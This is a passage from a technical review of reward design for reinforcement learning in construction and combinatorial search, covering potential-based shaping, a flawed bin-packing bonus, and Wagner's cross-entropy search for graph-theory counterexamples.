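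Two systems apply the idea to language models, using estimated scores for intermediate states. *RewardFlow* (2026) combines several attempts at a task into one graph of states, scores the states based on the successful endings, and rewards each action by the change in score. Detours earn negative rewards, but an action in a failed attempt can earn a positive one if another attempt found a route to success. *GraphPO* (2026) scores a reasoning state by the verified answers reached from it. To discourage repetition, it multiplies each change in score by a factor that is smaller when the states before and after the step are similar. Equal gains can then earn different rewards, so the sum of rewards no longer telescopes.

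### Sharing a reward among the items of a set

Sometimes an agent must choose a set of actions at once, such as a group of locations for sensors, and receives one reward for the set. In *Building action sets in a deep reinforcement learner* (Wang, Sinha and colleagues, 2021), the agent builds the set item by item, and each item receives a share of the reward according to its marginal contribution. This significantly sped up and stabilised learning in two test environments.

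If an item's marginal contribution is the value it adds to the items already chosen, the contributions add up to the value of the whole set, but they depend on the order in which items are chosen. Suppose two sensors each cover 6 rooms, with 4 rooms in common, so together they cover 8. The first sensor earns 6 and the second only 2, although they are equally useful. If two items are worthless apart but valuable together, the first earns nothing and the second earns their full value. Measuring each contribution as the value lost when the item is removed from the complete set treats the sensors equally, because removing either one loses 2 rooms. However, these contributions add up to 4 instead of 8.

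### Rewards for ruling out bad values

*Learning a Generic Value-Selection Heuristic Inside a Constraint Programming Solver* (Marty, François and colleagues, 2023) presents a way to reward progress without scoring the partial object directly. A constraint programming solver keeps a list of possible values for every variable, including the one for the objective value being minimized. Each time the agent fixes a variable, the solver deletes values that it can tell have become impossible, a step called propagation.

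When the aim is to minimize an objective, the agent receives a reward for every high objective value that propagation rules out and a penalty for every low one. The solver divides the total by the initial number of possible objective values. At the end, the agent receives −1 for an invalid solution and 0 for a valid one.

Suppose the cost can initially be any whole number from 1 to 10. Reaching a solution with a cost of 3 rules out seven higher costs and two lower ones, so the return is (7 − 2)/10 = 0.5. For a solution with a cost of 4, the return is (6 − 3)/10 = 0.3. If the solver removes values only from the ends of the range, the order of removal doesn't matter, and each extra unit of cost lowers the return by 0.2. Marty and colleagues use no discounting, so this reward also telescopes for valid solutions.

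They compared it with a terminal reward and kept the rest of the system unchanged. Training was more stable, and the resulting agents were as good or better. The benefit was largest in graph colouring, where neighbouring nodes need different colours and the agent should use as few colours as possible. Each new colour immediately rules out a solution with fewer colours, so the agent receives a useful penalty at once. In the maximum independent set problem, the agent selects as many nodes as possible without selecting two neighbours. Early choices there often have no immediate effect on the range of possible objective values, so the reward stays sparse, but it still performed no worse than the terminal reward.

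On colouring problems with 80 nodes, the full system found an optimal solution after exploring 120 search states on average. Random choices and two standard heuristics needed more than 7,000. These figures also reflect the trained network and a different search procedure, so they do not measure the effect of the reward alone.

### A smooth field around the targets

In *Learning to Build*, Wang and colleagues replace a sparse +1 reward with a smooth field that adds two bell-shaped curves at each target. One has a standard deviation of one block side and guides the structure toward the target from a distance, while the other is a tenth as wide and marks the exact point.

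The reward based on this field is also a form of difference reward. The blocks stay in place and do not overlap, so the reward for each block equals the rise in the structure's total score. Without discounting, the rewards would add up to the final score. But this score measures material near the targets, so an agent could in principle get more reward by piling blocks around one target than by reaching another. The exact incentive is harder to predict because of discounting, the penalty for material and the rule that an episode ends when the structure reaches all targets.

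Wang and colleagues trained five agents for 50 episodes each on 15 two-dimensional tasks with γ = 0.9. The agents learned to use fewer blocks, reducing the average structure from about 10 blocks to 5 or 6, and solved 13 to 14 tasks on average. One saved version solved all 15, including one in which it laid a counterweight to support an overhang that reached the target. The field therefore did not prevent it from learning a step whose benefit came later.

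The researchers then used this version to control a real robot, which completed 12 of 14 tasks, 10 of them on the first try. One task failed because the gripper would have hit other blocks, and the other because small placement errors accumulated. On simulated layouts halfway between two training tasks, the success rate fell to about 50%. All these results come from agents trained with the smooth field, so they do not show how much that field improved on the +1 reward.

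### Why the right total is not enough

At γ = 1, the bridge route earns five times as much as the short route, but its first two rewards are still negative. An agent that counts only these two rewards calculates a total of −0.083, compared with +0.083 for the short route. The totals are equal after three rewards, and the bridge route moves ahead after the fourth, with a total of 0.25.

This matters for Q-learning with n = 1, where each update uses one actual reward and an estimate of the rest. If the network's initial estimate of later rewards is zero, its estimate for the first bridging brick is −0.05. The agent then lays that brick only when it explores at random, so it rarely gets the experience that would correct the estimate. Dai and colleagues call the one-step update potentially too myopic, so they allowed larger values of n. But even with n = 5, the agent has to complete the bridge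 before the update can include its benefits. Late in training, their agents acted randomly 5% of the time. At that rate, an agent takes two random steps in a row once in 400 tries, and few of those pairs would be the right two bricks.

Policy gradient methods can avoid relying on a faulty value estimate by using the full return. But with full returns, no discounting and an accurate baseline, the difference reward gives the same update as a terminal reward. The remaining rewards add up to the final score minus the current score. An accurate baseline predicts this difference, so the current score cancels when the baseline is subtracted from the return. The difference reward can help while the baseline is still inaccurate, but it adds no information about which final objects an intermediate object can lead to.

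The agent also judges each brick by how it usually continues building, which may be far from the best continuation. Suppose that after laying the two bridging bricks, it either completes the route and earns 0.417 in total or stops and earns −0.083. Starting the bridge then beats the short route on average only if the agent completes it more than one time in three. Until it does, it earns more on average from the worse building.

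## Adding hints that leave the goal unchanged

A partial object's current score may understate how promising it is. For example, a bridging brick that lowers the IoU may let the agent reach the rest of the target. The designer could give extra reward for such bricks, but the agent might then lay bridges just to collect the bonus. Potential-based shaping avoids this problem. The designer chooses a potential Φ, a numerical estimate of how promising each partial object is, and adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward at each step. The agent gets a bonus when it moves to a more promising object and loses that bonus if it moves back.

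### What the theorem guarantees

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that the same policies are best with or without these hints.

Other hints lack this guarantee. The slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) give a small example in which an agent follows a short path to a goal. The agent receives −1 for each move and 100 for reaching the goal. Suppose the designer adds 3 for every move toward the goal and nothing for moves away from it. A move forward then gives 2 and a move back gives −1, so the agent gains 1 each time it goes forward and back. Without discounting, it does best to repeat this forever. If the designer instead assigns potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 to the places along the path, the move back also loses 3. The two moves then total −2, as they did before the designer added any hints.

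The proof that the hints are safe is a discounted version of the telescoping sum behind the difference reward. Over three steps, with potentials Φ₀ to Φ₃, the hints contribute

(γΦ₁ − Φ₀) + γ(γΦ₂ − Φ₁) + γ²(γΦ₃ − Φ₂) = γ³Φ₃ − Φ₀

to the return. The γ inside each hint matches the extra discount on the next one, so every intermediate potential cancels. If the last potential is zero, only −Φ₀ remains. The agent cannot change the starting object, so the hints shift the return of every possible construction by the same amount.

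This holds for each run, so it also holds on average when actions have random outcomes. Klassen points out that the shift is the same for every policy. Potential-based shaping therefore preserves near-optimal policies as well as optimal ones. It also preserves the best policy that a small neural network can represent, even if the network can't represent the best policy overall.

Ng and colleagues also proved that the potential form is necessary when the designer knows nothing about the task. For any other kind of hint, there is a possible task in which the hint makes a worse policy look best. Other hints are still harmless in some tasks. Suppose the best brick building beats all others by at least 0.05 in IoU, and the designer adds bonuses for red bricks that can never total more than 0.01. The best building stays the same, but only because its lead in this task is larger than the bonuses.

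### The potential of a finished object

The sum above contains γ³Φ₃, the discounted potential of the finished object. In a task that never ends, the corresponding term shrinks to zero if the potentials are bounded and γ is below 1. But a construction task ends, and it can end with different objects, so a nonzero final potential acts as an extra reward for finishing with a particular object.

Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, uses an example with two final states to show how shaping can change which one the agent prefers. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. An agent that starts from a state with a potential of 0 receives a shaped reward of 1,000γ for reaching the first and 100 + 10γ for reaching the second. It therefore prefers the first, which has no reward of its own, whenever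 γ is greater than 10/99, or about 0.1.

The solution is to set the potential to zero wherever an episode ends, including when the agent runs out of steps. A partial object that ends one episode can keep its usual potential in episodes where construction continues. Grześ had earlier proposed omitting the last hint, but this is not enough. The potential of the object before the last step would stay in the return, and that potential can also differ from one construction to another.

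If the potential has risen throughout the construction, setting it to zero at the end makes the last hint a large negative number that cancels all the earlier hints. The agent receives this negative hint on every route, so it doesn't punish finishing, though it may look as if it does.

### The hints on the bridge route

In the earlier brick example, the agent can lay one half-correct brick and finish with an IoU of 0.333, or lay two bridging bricks and three correct ones and finish with 0.667. Suppose it receives the final IoU as a terminal reward, and the designer uses the partial object's IoU as the potential, with γ = 0.9.

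| Brick added on the bridge route | IoU | Terminal reward | Hint | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First bridging brick | 0.200 | 0 | −0.070 | −0.070 |
| Second bridging brick | 0.167 | 0 | −0.050 | −0.050 |
| First correct brick | 0.333 | 0 | +0.133 | +0.133 |
| Second correct brick | 0.500 | 0 | +0.117 | +0.117 |
| Third correct brick | 0.667 | 0.667 | −0.500 | +0.167 |

Without hints, the return is 0.437 for the bridge route and 0.333 for the short route. With hints, the returns are 0.187 and 0.083. Both fall by 0.25, the potential of the first brick, so the bridge route's return is still higher by the same margin.

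The hints also preserve any faults in the original reward, so they cannot help if the discounted return is already higher for the wrong object. At γ = 0.75, discounting reduces the bridge route's terminal reward to 0.211, and the short route has the higher return with or without hints. The bridge route has the higher return only at discount factors above about 0.84.

At γ = 1, the total reward at each step is the change in IoU, so the difference reward is the same as a terminal reward shaped with IoU as the potential.

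If the designer forgets to set the final potential to zero, the damage depends on how the potential ranks finished objects. Nasrin suggests using the negative of the objective as the potential when the objective is to be minimised, and refers only to the standard conditions for shaping. If all episodes have the same length, failing to zero this potential at the end counts the objective a second time, which leaves the best policy unchanged. A potential that ranks finished objects differently from the objective is more dangerous, and a recent experiment on bin packing appears to have used one.

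### A shaped reward for packing bins

In one-dimensional bin packing, the agent packs items of given sizes into as few bins of capacity C as possible. *Deep Reinforcement Learning on Item-Compatibility Graphs for One-Dimensional Bin Packing* (Aydın, 2026) starts with every item in its own bin. Each action merges two bins whose contents fit together, and the episode ends when no two bins can merge. With items of size 1, 2, 4, 5 and 9 and C = 11, the agent could merge 1 with 5 and then add 2. No more bins can merge, so it ends with three. If it had merged 2 with 9 and combined 1, 4 and 5, it would have needed only two.

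Each merge removes one bin, so the final number of bins equals the number of items minus the number of merges. Aydın gives the agent a reward of +1 for each merge, without discounting, so the agent gets the highest return by using the fewest bins.

The shaped version adds a bonus of 2ab/C² for merging bins with loads a and b. This is the increase in

Φ = Σ(load/C)²,

summed over all bins, because (a + b)² is larger than a² + b² by 2ab. With a capacity of 100, a merge of two loads of 50 earns a bonus of 0.5, and a merge of two loads of 10 earns only 0.02. The bonus encourages the agent to create well-filled bins early.

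Aydın trained a graph neural network with each reward, using PPO, a policy gradient method that limits how much each update can change the policy. Each training run consisted of 32,000 packings of 50 items, with item sizes drawn uniformly from 1 to 100 and bins of capacity 100. The test set contained 1,615 problems of up to 1,000 items, from nine families. In testing, the program kept five partial packings in parallel, sampled several merges for each, and returned the best finished packing. Aydın repeated this with three random seeds and measured the gap, the percentage by which the number of bins used exceeded the best known number.

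The table also includes first-fit decreasing, a heuristic that takes the items from largest to smallest and puts each into the first bin with enough room.

| Problem family | +1 per merge | Shaped reward | Change with shaping | First-fit decreasing | Problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falkenauer T | 11.88% | 10.47% | −1.41 points | 14.69% | 80 |
| Wäscher | 5.45% | 5.52% | +0.07 points | 5.45% | 17 |
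| Scholl 2 | 2.31% | 2.99% | +0.68 points | 3.01% | 480 |
| Schwerin 2 | 4.82% | 6.09% | +1.27 points | 4.90% | 100 |
| Schwerin 1 | 5.56% | 7.48% | +1.92 points | 5.56% | 100 |
| Scholl 1 | 0.51% | 2.58% | +2.07 points | 0.47% | 720 |
| Scholl 3 | 4.40% | 7.18% | +2.78 points | 6.06% | 10 |
| Falkenauer U | 1.28% | 4.20% | +2.92 points | 1.37% | 80 |
| Hard28 | 1.21% | 5.49% | +4.28 points | 1.20% | 28 |
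| All problems | 2.31% | 3.81% | +1.50 points | 2.66% | 1,615 |
| Problems solved optimally | 729 | 342 | −387 | 795 | 1,615 |

The shaped reward improved the results on only one of the nine families, Falkenauer T, where the best packing fills every bin exactly with three items, and made them worse on the other eight. Overall, the agent with the shaped reward did worse than the simple heuristic and found fewer than half as many optimal packings as the agent with the plain reward.

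Aydın also tried a terminal reward equal to minus the number of bins. On the 60-item Falkenauer T problems, the agent trained this way used 22.80 bins on average, while the agent that received +1 per merge used 22.65. Both rewards rank finished packings in the same order, so this small difference must come from the learning process or from chance.

Aydın used only one training seed, so the differences may be due to chance. In a separate test on small problems, four training runs with identical settings differed by up to 0.4 bins. On a problem that needs 20 bins, that is 2 percentage points, more than the shaped reward's gain on Falkenauer T. The loss on Hard28 is harder to attribute to chance, because it is about three bins on problems that need roughly 70. Still, all nine results for the shaped reward come from the same trained network, so they are not independent evidence.

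When the agent trained with the plain reward always took its most probable merge, it used the same average number of bins as first-fit decreasing on six sets of test problems. Its advantage over that heuristic therefore came from sampling several alternatives during the search.

### How the bin-packing bonus changes the goal

Aydın calls the bonus potential-based, but the reward as described never subtracts the potential of the finished packing. The consequences below follow from the formula, and Aydın did not test them.

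Without discounting, the bonuses add up to the final potential minus the starting potential. The agent therefore maximises the number of merges plus the final Φ. This gives each bin in the finished packing a penalty of 1 − (load/C)² instead of 1. The penalty is 0 for a full bin, 0.75 for a half-full bin, and almost 1 for a nearly empty bin. The agent may therefore use an extra bin if this lets it fill other bins more tightly.

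For example, suppose there are 2,400 items of size 1 and the capacity is 100. The agent could finish with any of these packings:

| Finished packing | Bins | Merges | Final Φ | Merges + final Φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 bins at 100 | 24 | 2,376 | 24.00 | 2,400.00 |
| 32 bins at 75 | 32 | 2,368 | 18.00 | 2,386.00 |
| 14 bins at 100, 18 at 51 and one at 82 | 33 | 2,367 | 19.35 | 2,386.35 |

All three packings are valid end points because no two bins in any of them can merge. The packing with 33 bins gets a shaped reward 0.35 higher than the one with 32. The starting potential is 0.24 in every case, so it doesn't affect the comparison.

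The best packing, with 24 full bins, remains the best under the shaped reward. This holds whenever the items can fill every bin exactly, because such a packing receives no penalty and no packing can do better than that. The items in Falkenauer T can fill every bin exactly, which may help explain why the shaped reward did no harm there. But an agent that does not find the perfect packing has to choose among imperfect ones, and the shaped reward can rank those in the wrong order.

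Aydın specifies a reward of 0 at termination, but this does not solve the problem because a final reward of 0 is not the same as a final potential of 0. If the last merge earned nothing, the potential of the packing just before it would remain in the return, which is the flaw Grześ found in the earlier proposal.

To correct the reward, the designer would give the last merge a reward of 1 minus the potential of the packing before it. The agent's best policy would again be to use the fewest bins. But this correction would probably remove most of the guidance. Aydın trains the agent on full, undiscounted returns, so an accurate baseline would cancel the corrected hints, just as it cancels the intermediate scores of a difference reward.

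By the same reasoning, the uncorrected bonus helps the agent tell good merges from bad ones only through the potential of the finished packing, which is also the part of the bonus that changes the goal. Aydın instead attributes the poor results to the dense bonus biasing the agent toward tight local packings, which help only in some problem families. The two explanations are compatible because a final potential based on squared loads rewards tightly filled bins. Comparing the uncorrected bonus with the corrected reward could show how much the changed goal contributed to the poor results.

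Another option would be a smaller bonus. Aydın multiplies the bonus by a weight λ but only reports results for λ = 1. The final potential cannot exceed the total size of the items divided by C, which averages about 25 in the training problems. With λ below 1/25, the bonus could not make up for an extra bin in a typical training problem, so it would only help the agent choose between packings with the same number of bins.

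### Why the ideal potential is the optimal value

A potential can leave the goal unchanged and still be useless as a hint. For example, the IoU potential penalises both bridging bricks, although they are necessary. A useful potential reflects what the agent can still build from the current object. The ideal one is the *optimal value function*, which gives the highest expected return the agent can still obtain from each state.

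In the brick example without discounting, the optimal value at the start is 0.667, because the agent can still reach that IoU. Laying the two bridging bricks does not change this value, so the agent gets a reward of 0 for each of them and for every correct brick after them. The half-correct brick on the short route ends the construction with a reward of 0.333 − 0.667 = −0.333. The agent can therefore tell from its first brick which route is better.

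A designer who knew the optimal value of every partial object would already have solved the problem, so in practice the designer has to approximate it. Ng and colleagues built potentials from distances and subgoals. As Klassen explains, one of their tests used a grid in which each move succeeds with probability 0.8. Their potential was minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, which is roughly minus the number of moves still needed. In another test, the agent had to collect flags in a fixed order, and the potential depended on how many it had already collected. A designer of a construction task could count completed parts in the same way, but this works well only if the parts don't interfere with each other.

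### Hints as starting values

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that for Q-learning, potential-based hints do the same work as a different set of starting estimates. Imagine two agents with the same experiences. The first receives hints. The second receives none, but its initial estimate for every action in a state is higher by the potential of that state. After each step, the second agent compares its old estimate with the reward plus its estimate for the next state:

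r + γ[Φ(next) + best estimate at next] − [Φ(current) + old estimate].

The two potentials in this expression add up to γΦ(next) − Φ(current), which is exactly the hint the first agent receives. Both agents therefore change their estimates by the same amount at every step. Their estimates always differ by Φ, which is the same for all actions in a state, so any rule that chooses actions by comparing their estimates will behave identically for both agents. The usual rules work this way, whether they always take the action with the highest estimate, occasionally take a random one instead, or make actions with higher estimates more probable.

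The equivalence also explains the condition on the final potential. No rewards follow a finished object, so Q-learning fixes its value at zero, and a nonzero starting value there would never be corrected.

The proof assumes that the agent stores a separate estimate for every state and action, as the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also notes. Agents that build large objects face too many partial objects to do this, so they use neural networks, in which an update for one partial object also changes the estimates for others. Hints may still help these agents, but they are no longer exactly the same as new starting values.

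If hints only set the agent's starting values, the agent has to unlearn bad ones. Wiewiora warns that estimates that start too low can make the time needed to find a goal grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. When actions have predictable outcomes, the time grows much more slowly if estimates start too high, because the agent keeps trying options it has not yet explored. Even this slower growth is a problem in brick building, where the number of states is enormous.

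### Good potentials with slow learning

Even the ideal potential can fail to speed up learning. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, used the optimal value function as the potential on a 25 × 25 grid where the agent had to get from one corner to the opposite one. With this potential, the best moves earn exactly 0 and all other moves earn less.

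The result depended on the agent's starting estimates. When they were all 1 or all −1, the agent had not learned the task after 100,000 steps. If the estimates start too high, the agent has to try every action, possibly several times, before it can recognise the best one. If they start too low, the agent tends to repeat the first action it tries, even a poor one, because it looks better than the rest. With estimates of 0, the agent learned quickly, but its performance took much longer to stabilise because untried actions looked as good as the best ones.

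Müller and Kudenko propose adding a constant to the potential to make up for badly chosen starting estimates. The final potential must stay at zero, so at γ = 0.9, raising all the other potentials by 1 lowers every ordinary hint by 0.1 and the last hint by 1. The designer can use this to make good steps look better than the agent's starting estimates and poor steps look worse. But the large change at the last step can push the agent toward ending the episode regardless of the final state, or discourage it from ending the episode at all. Müller and Kudenko therefore consider the method less suitable when episodes are short or when the choice of final state matters, and both are often true of construction tasks.

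Multiplying the potential by a constant helps less. In a task that gives a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, with starting estimates of 0, all potentials before the end must lie between 0 and 1. Otherwise, reaching the goal may look like a loss or a useless ending may look like a gain. Scaling within these limits cannot correct a mismatch between the rewards and the starting estimates.

Discounting creates another problem for potentials that can take any value, like the IoU. If the potential is positive, a small improvement can produce a negative hint. At γ = 0.75, a brick that raises the IoU from 0.5 to 0.6 gets a hint of 0.75 × 0.6 − 0.5 = −0.05. Starting from 0.5, the IoU has to rise by more than about 0.167 for the hint to be positive. Later rewards make up for this in the full return, but an agent that has not yet learned to predict them may avoid a good brick. At γ = 1, every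 improvement produces a positive hint.

These results show that the theorem guarantees little about training. The theorem compares the exact returns of policies, whereas a learning agent works with a limited number of samples and imperfect estimates. Hints change the agent's early choices and therefore the experiences it learns from, so it may end up with a better or worse policy than it would have found without them, although the best policy is the same either way.

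### Potentials for actions and uncertain progress

*Reinforcement Learning* describes a potential that depends on the next action as well as the state. A designer could then give a high potential to laying a bridge in a particular place without giving one to every other action from the same partial object.

The overview also describes a method that multiplies each hint by an adjustable weight, so that the agent can rely less on bad hints. But if this weight differs between states, the potentials generally no longer cancel, and the guarantee no longer applies. Some methods learn the shaping function from data, and they must meet the same condition on the final potential to keep the guarantee.

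*Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) deals with multi-stage tasks in which noisy observations leave the agent unsure which stage it has reached. The agent gives each stage a probability, and the potential is the average of the stages' potentials, weighted by these probabilities. If the agent gives an 80% probability to a stage with a potential of 2 and 20% to a stage with a potential of 1, the combined potential is 1.8. A robot that can't see whether its last brick is firmly attached could use this kind of potential.

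### Potentials from a constraint solver

In *Shaping Reward Signals in Reinforcement Learning Using Constraint Programming*, Yin, Cappart and Pesant (2025) compute the potential from a model of the task's rules instead of designing it by hand. They tested the method on Blocks World, a standard planning problem in which the agent moves one block at a time until the stacks match a given arrangement.

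A constraint solver represents the return and each remaining move as variables. It first removes returns that have become impossible, then uses belief propagation to estimate how often each remaining return occurs among the sequences of moves that solve the task. The potential is the average return under these estimates.

For example, suppose block B is on block A and the agent has to put A on B within four moves, with a reward of −1 per move. The solver's model contains one solution with two moves and two with four moves, including one that reaches the goal, then undoes and repeats the last move. The average return is (−2 − 4 − 4)/3 = −3.33. If the agent puts B on the ground, the average return for the remaining moves rises to −2.33. The hint is therefore +1, which cancels the −1 for the move. If the agent then puts A on B, the task ends and the potential is 0, so the agent receives 2.33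 − 1 = 1.33. If it puts B back on A instead, it receives −0.67.

This potential is an average over possible solutions, so it is usually lower than the optimal value, which is −2 at the start of this example. It can still rank the next moves correctly, as it does here. The potential also depends on how many moves are left, and the theorem allows potentials that change over time. Yin and colleagues set the potential to zero both when the agent reaches the goal and when it runs out of moves.

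The agents trained on problems that started with 2 blocks and grew to 12 as the agents improved, with ten random seeds for each reward. All ten agents with the full method completed the training within 500 epochs, compared with five of ten with the original reward of 1 for success and −0.01 for each move. On new problems with 50 blocks, agents with the shaped reward solved 96% to 99%, depending on how detailed the constraint model was. Agents with the original reward solved 69% on average, including those that had not completed the training.

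Without belief propagation, the solver averaged all returns it had not ruled out, and the agents' success rate fell to 0% before they got past 10 blocks. With belief propagation, even the simplest constraint model worked about as well as the others during training, and it took the least time to compute. The solver still adds computation to every training step, so agents that learn from fewer examples do not necessarily finish training sooner.

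The comparison does not isolate the effect of the potential, because the shaped version also penalized each move by 1 instead of 0.01 and used a discount factor of 1 instead of 0.99. Yin and colleagues also divided the rewards from failed attempts by 20 to keep them within a suitable range, but left the rewards from successful attempts unchanged. The theorem does not cover scaling that depends on how the episode ends. They argue that the scaling should not introduce a bias, since success still brings a higher return than failure, and they point to the good results on larger problems.

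### A comparison across planning tasks

The benefit was much smaller in a broader comparison of rewards. *Understanding Reward Shaping in Planning* (Shuhailo, Ghaffari and colleagues, 2026) tested nine training signals on nine kinds of problems from the 2023 International Planning Competition. It used the same network and learning algorithm for nearly all signals and ran each signal three times. The potential was the negative of a planning heuristic's estimate of the remaining cost.

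Agents with potential-based shaping solved 41.6% of the problems on average, the highest share for any of the nine signals. Agents with a terminal reward came second with 40.4%, and those rewarded for the change in the number of achieved subgoals solved 39.5%. Shaping helped most with stacking blocks, where the share rose from 62.9% with the terminal reward to 70.2%, and with planning routes for rovers, where it rose from 56.4% to 60.7%. On problems with ferries and lifts, the terminal reward did slightly better.

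The agents with potential-based shaping also often found much longer solutions. The study measured success on the training problems, so its results show how well the signals help agents search for solutions, but not whether the agents can solve new problems. Shuhailo and colleagues conclude that the choice of reward had a limited effect in their setting, and that rewards with better theoretical properties did not consistently improve learning.

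## Scoring only finished objects or new best results

In the planning tests by Shuhailo and colleagues, agents solved almost as many problems with a plain terminal reward as with the best shaped reward. A designer may therefore prefer to leave partial objects unscored and look for better ways to learn from final scores. The agent can imitate the best finished objects in each batch, or treat each finished object as a win or a loss against the agent's recent results. Similarly, an agent that keeps changing a complete solution can be rewarded only when the solution beats the best one so far.

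### Imitating the best of each batch

Many conjectures in graph theory state that an inequality holds for every graph of some kind, so a single graph that violates it refutes the conjecture. Checking every graph is feasible only when the graphs are small. Jooken (2025), in *Computer-assisted graph theory*, puts the number of different graphs with 13 nodes at about 50 trillion.

Wagner (2021), in *Constructions in combinatorics via neural networks*, instead trained a neural network to build counterexamples, using the *deep cross-entropy method*. The agent goes through all pairs of nodes in a fixed order and decides for each pair whether to join it with an edge. A graph with 19 nodes has 171 pairs, so it takes 171 decisions. The network receives one list that marks the edges chosen so far and another that marks the pair under consideration. Its output is the probability of adding the edge.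 Training repeats five steps:

1. The network builds a large batch of graphs, drawing each decision at random from its own probabilities.
2. The program scores every finished graph.
3. It sorts the graphs by score and discards all but a top fraction, the elite.
4. For every decision in the elite graphs, it adjusts the network slightly so that the same decision becomes more probable in the same situation.
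5. It carries the very best graphs over to the next batch, where they compete with the new ones.

The method is named after the cross-entropy loss used in the fourth step. This loss is large when the network gave a low probability to a decision in an elite graph.

Wagner gave no rewards before the graph was complete. Such rewards might have helped Q-learning, which took a long time to train with feedback only at the end. But they would have caused other problems, and designing them would have required knowledge of the conjecture. Because Wagner scored only finished graphs, anyone can apply the same program to a new conjecture by changing one function.

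### Why only the ranking matters

Ghebleh, Al-Yakoob and colleagues (2024) point out in *Reinforcement learning for graph theory, I. Reimplementation of Wagner's approach* that the deep cross-entropy method uses rewards only to select the elite. Its update therefore does not depend on the size of the reward, as a policy gradient update does. If the designer doubles or cubes every score, the method selects the same graphs and the network learns the same thing.

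This makes penalties easy to set. The conjectures usually apply only to connected graphs, so the program has to rule out disconnected ones. Ghebleh and colleagues give a disconnected graph a score of −1,000,000. *RLGT* (Damnjanović, Milivojević and colleagues, 2026) uses −10 for one group of conjectures and −2,000 for another. These penalties all have the same effect on elite selection as long as every disconnected graph ranks below every connected one.

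Other algorithms are more sensitive to the choice of reward, and the best choice depends on the algorithm. Damnjanović and colleagues also tried PPO and REINFORCE, a basic policy gradient method, with the change in score as the reward. Neither did well at building graphs edge by edge, and the researchers suspect that the large penalties destabilised training. But Mehrabian and colleagues had found that AlphaZero did much better with the change in score than with a terminal reward.

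The ranking also throws information away. A graph that barely makes the elite influences the network as much as one that is far better than all the others, except that the better one is more likely to survive into later batches.

### A counterexample and a near miss

One of Wagner's test cases is the conjecture that two properties of a connected graph with n nodes always sum to at least √(n − 1) + 1. The first is the largest eigenvalue of the graph's adjacency matrix, which tends to be higher in denser graphs. The second is the matching number, the largest number of edges that share no nodes. A star, whose only edges join one hub to every other node, reaches this lower bound exactly.

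For 19 nodes the bound is about 5.24. Wagner used the sum as the score and trained the network to minimize it. The network soon produced sparse graphs, then trees, and after about 5,000 batches it found a graph with a sum of √10 + 2, or about 5.16. This graph has two hubs with eight outer nodes each, joined through one node in the middle. The search typically takes a few hours on an ordinary computer. Stevanović had already refuted the conjecture, but with a graph of 600 nodes.

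A second search did not find a counterexample, but it led Wagner to one. The conjecture states that the average distance from the most central node to the others, plus a particular eigenvalue of the matrix of distances, is always positive. Wagner ran the method on graphs with 30 nodes for a few days, and the best graph had a sum of about 0.4. By the end, all the elite graphs had nearly the same structure, a long path with a star near its middle. Wagner stopped the training and enlarged this structure by hand to obtain a counterexample with 203 nodes, which is a path of 13 nodes with 190 more attached to a node next to its midpoint.

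The near miss was useful because the score measured how far each graph was from violating the inequality. If the score had been 1 for a counterexample and 0 for everything else, every graph in this search would have scored 0, and the network would have had nothing to learn from.

### Later versions and rival searches

Ghebleh and colleagues rewrote Wagner's program to produce results in minutes instead of hours or days. They applied it to 68 conjectured upper bounds on the largest eigenvalue of a graph's Laplacian matrix and refuted 25 of them, mostly with graphs of 20 nodes. Many of the counterexamples had no node with more than four edges. They then checked all connected graphs of this kind with up to 14 nodes and refuted five more bounds. One graph with 12 nodes violated 23 of the bounds.

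Damnjanović and colleagues later reproduced all 25 refutations with a more general program. They also found 14-node counterexamples to a conjecture about graph energy, the sum of the absolute values of a graph's eigenvalues. An earlier attempt with Wagner's method had only suggested what such counterexamples might look like. On a third problem, their agent found no counterexample. For many sizes up to 24 nodes, it matched or nearly matched the score of the graph that the conjecture says is best, which is weak evidence that the conjecture is true.

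This kind of search can work without neural networks. *Nested Monte Carlo search* tries each possible next step by completing the object at random and scoring the result, then follows the most successful sequence. *Refutation of Spectral Graph Theory Conjectures with Monte Carlo Search* (2022) introduced Monte Carlo methods for these problems. According to a follow-up, *Refutation of Spectral Graph Theory Conjectures with Search Algorithms* (2024), search algorithms refuted the conjecture about matching numbers in one second and the one about distances in 291 seconds. Like Wagner's method, these algorithms need no hand-made score for unfinished graphs, so much of Wagner's success may come from a good final score rather than from the network.

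The deep cross-entropy method is still in use. *AutoGraphForge* (2026), a system for discovering results in graph theory, offers it alongside Monte Carlo tree search, a logic solver and a simpler cross-entropy method. Language models can also replace the agent. In FunSearch, which Chen and Jiang (2026) describe in *Lectures on AI for Mathematics*, a language model proposes solutions and a program evaluates them. FunSearch found new cap sets, which are sets of points with no three on a line.

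### Where elite selection gets stuck

Ghebleh and colleagues estimate that a program learning from finished graphs has to score at least several hundred thousand of them before its network has learned enough. This is practical when each score takes a fraction of a millisecond to compute, but not when scoring is slow. In one of Wagner's problems, the score was the permanent of a matrix, a sum over all ways of picking one entry from each row and column. The method worked well on its own up to about 10 rows and columns, but the calculations took too long for larger matrices.

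One reason for the large number is the credit assignment problem, which arises with any terminal reward. Training reinforces every decision in an elite graph, including the bad ones, which lose influence only if most other elite graphs lack them. If a graph stays elite for many batches, training reinforces its bad decisions in each batch.

Ties cause a different problem. When many graphs have the same score, the program arbitrarily picks some of them for the elite and trains the network to repeat the random choices that produced them. Wagner had a related problem when searching for two graphs that share all the eigenvalues of a certain matrix but differ in another property. None of the scores Wagner tried worked particularly well, and the successful runs seemed largely due to luck.

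Late in training, most graphs in a batch are copies of one local optimum, so imitating the best of them changes nothing. Ghebleh and colleagues therefore make the agent act at random more often when the best score has not improved for some time. *Reinforcement learning for graph theory, II. Small Ramsey numbers* (Ghebleh, Al-Yakoob and colleagues, 2024) describes runs in which the score stopped improving after 300 to 400 batches, then suddenly improved more than 10,000 batches later.

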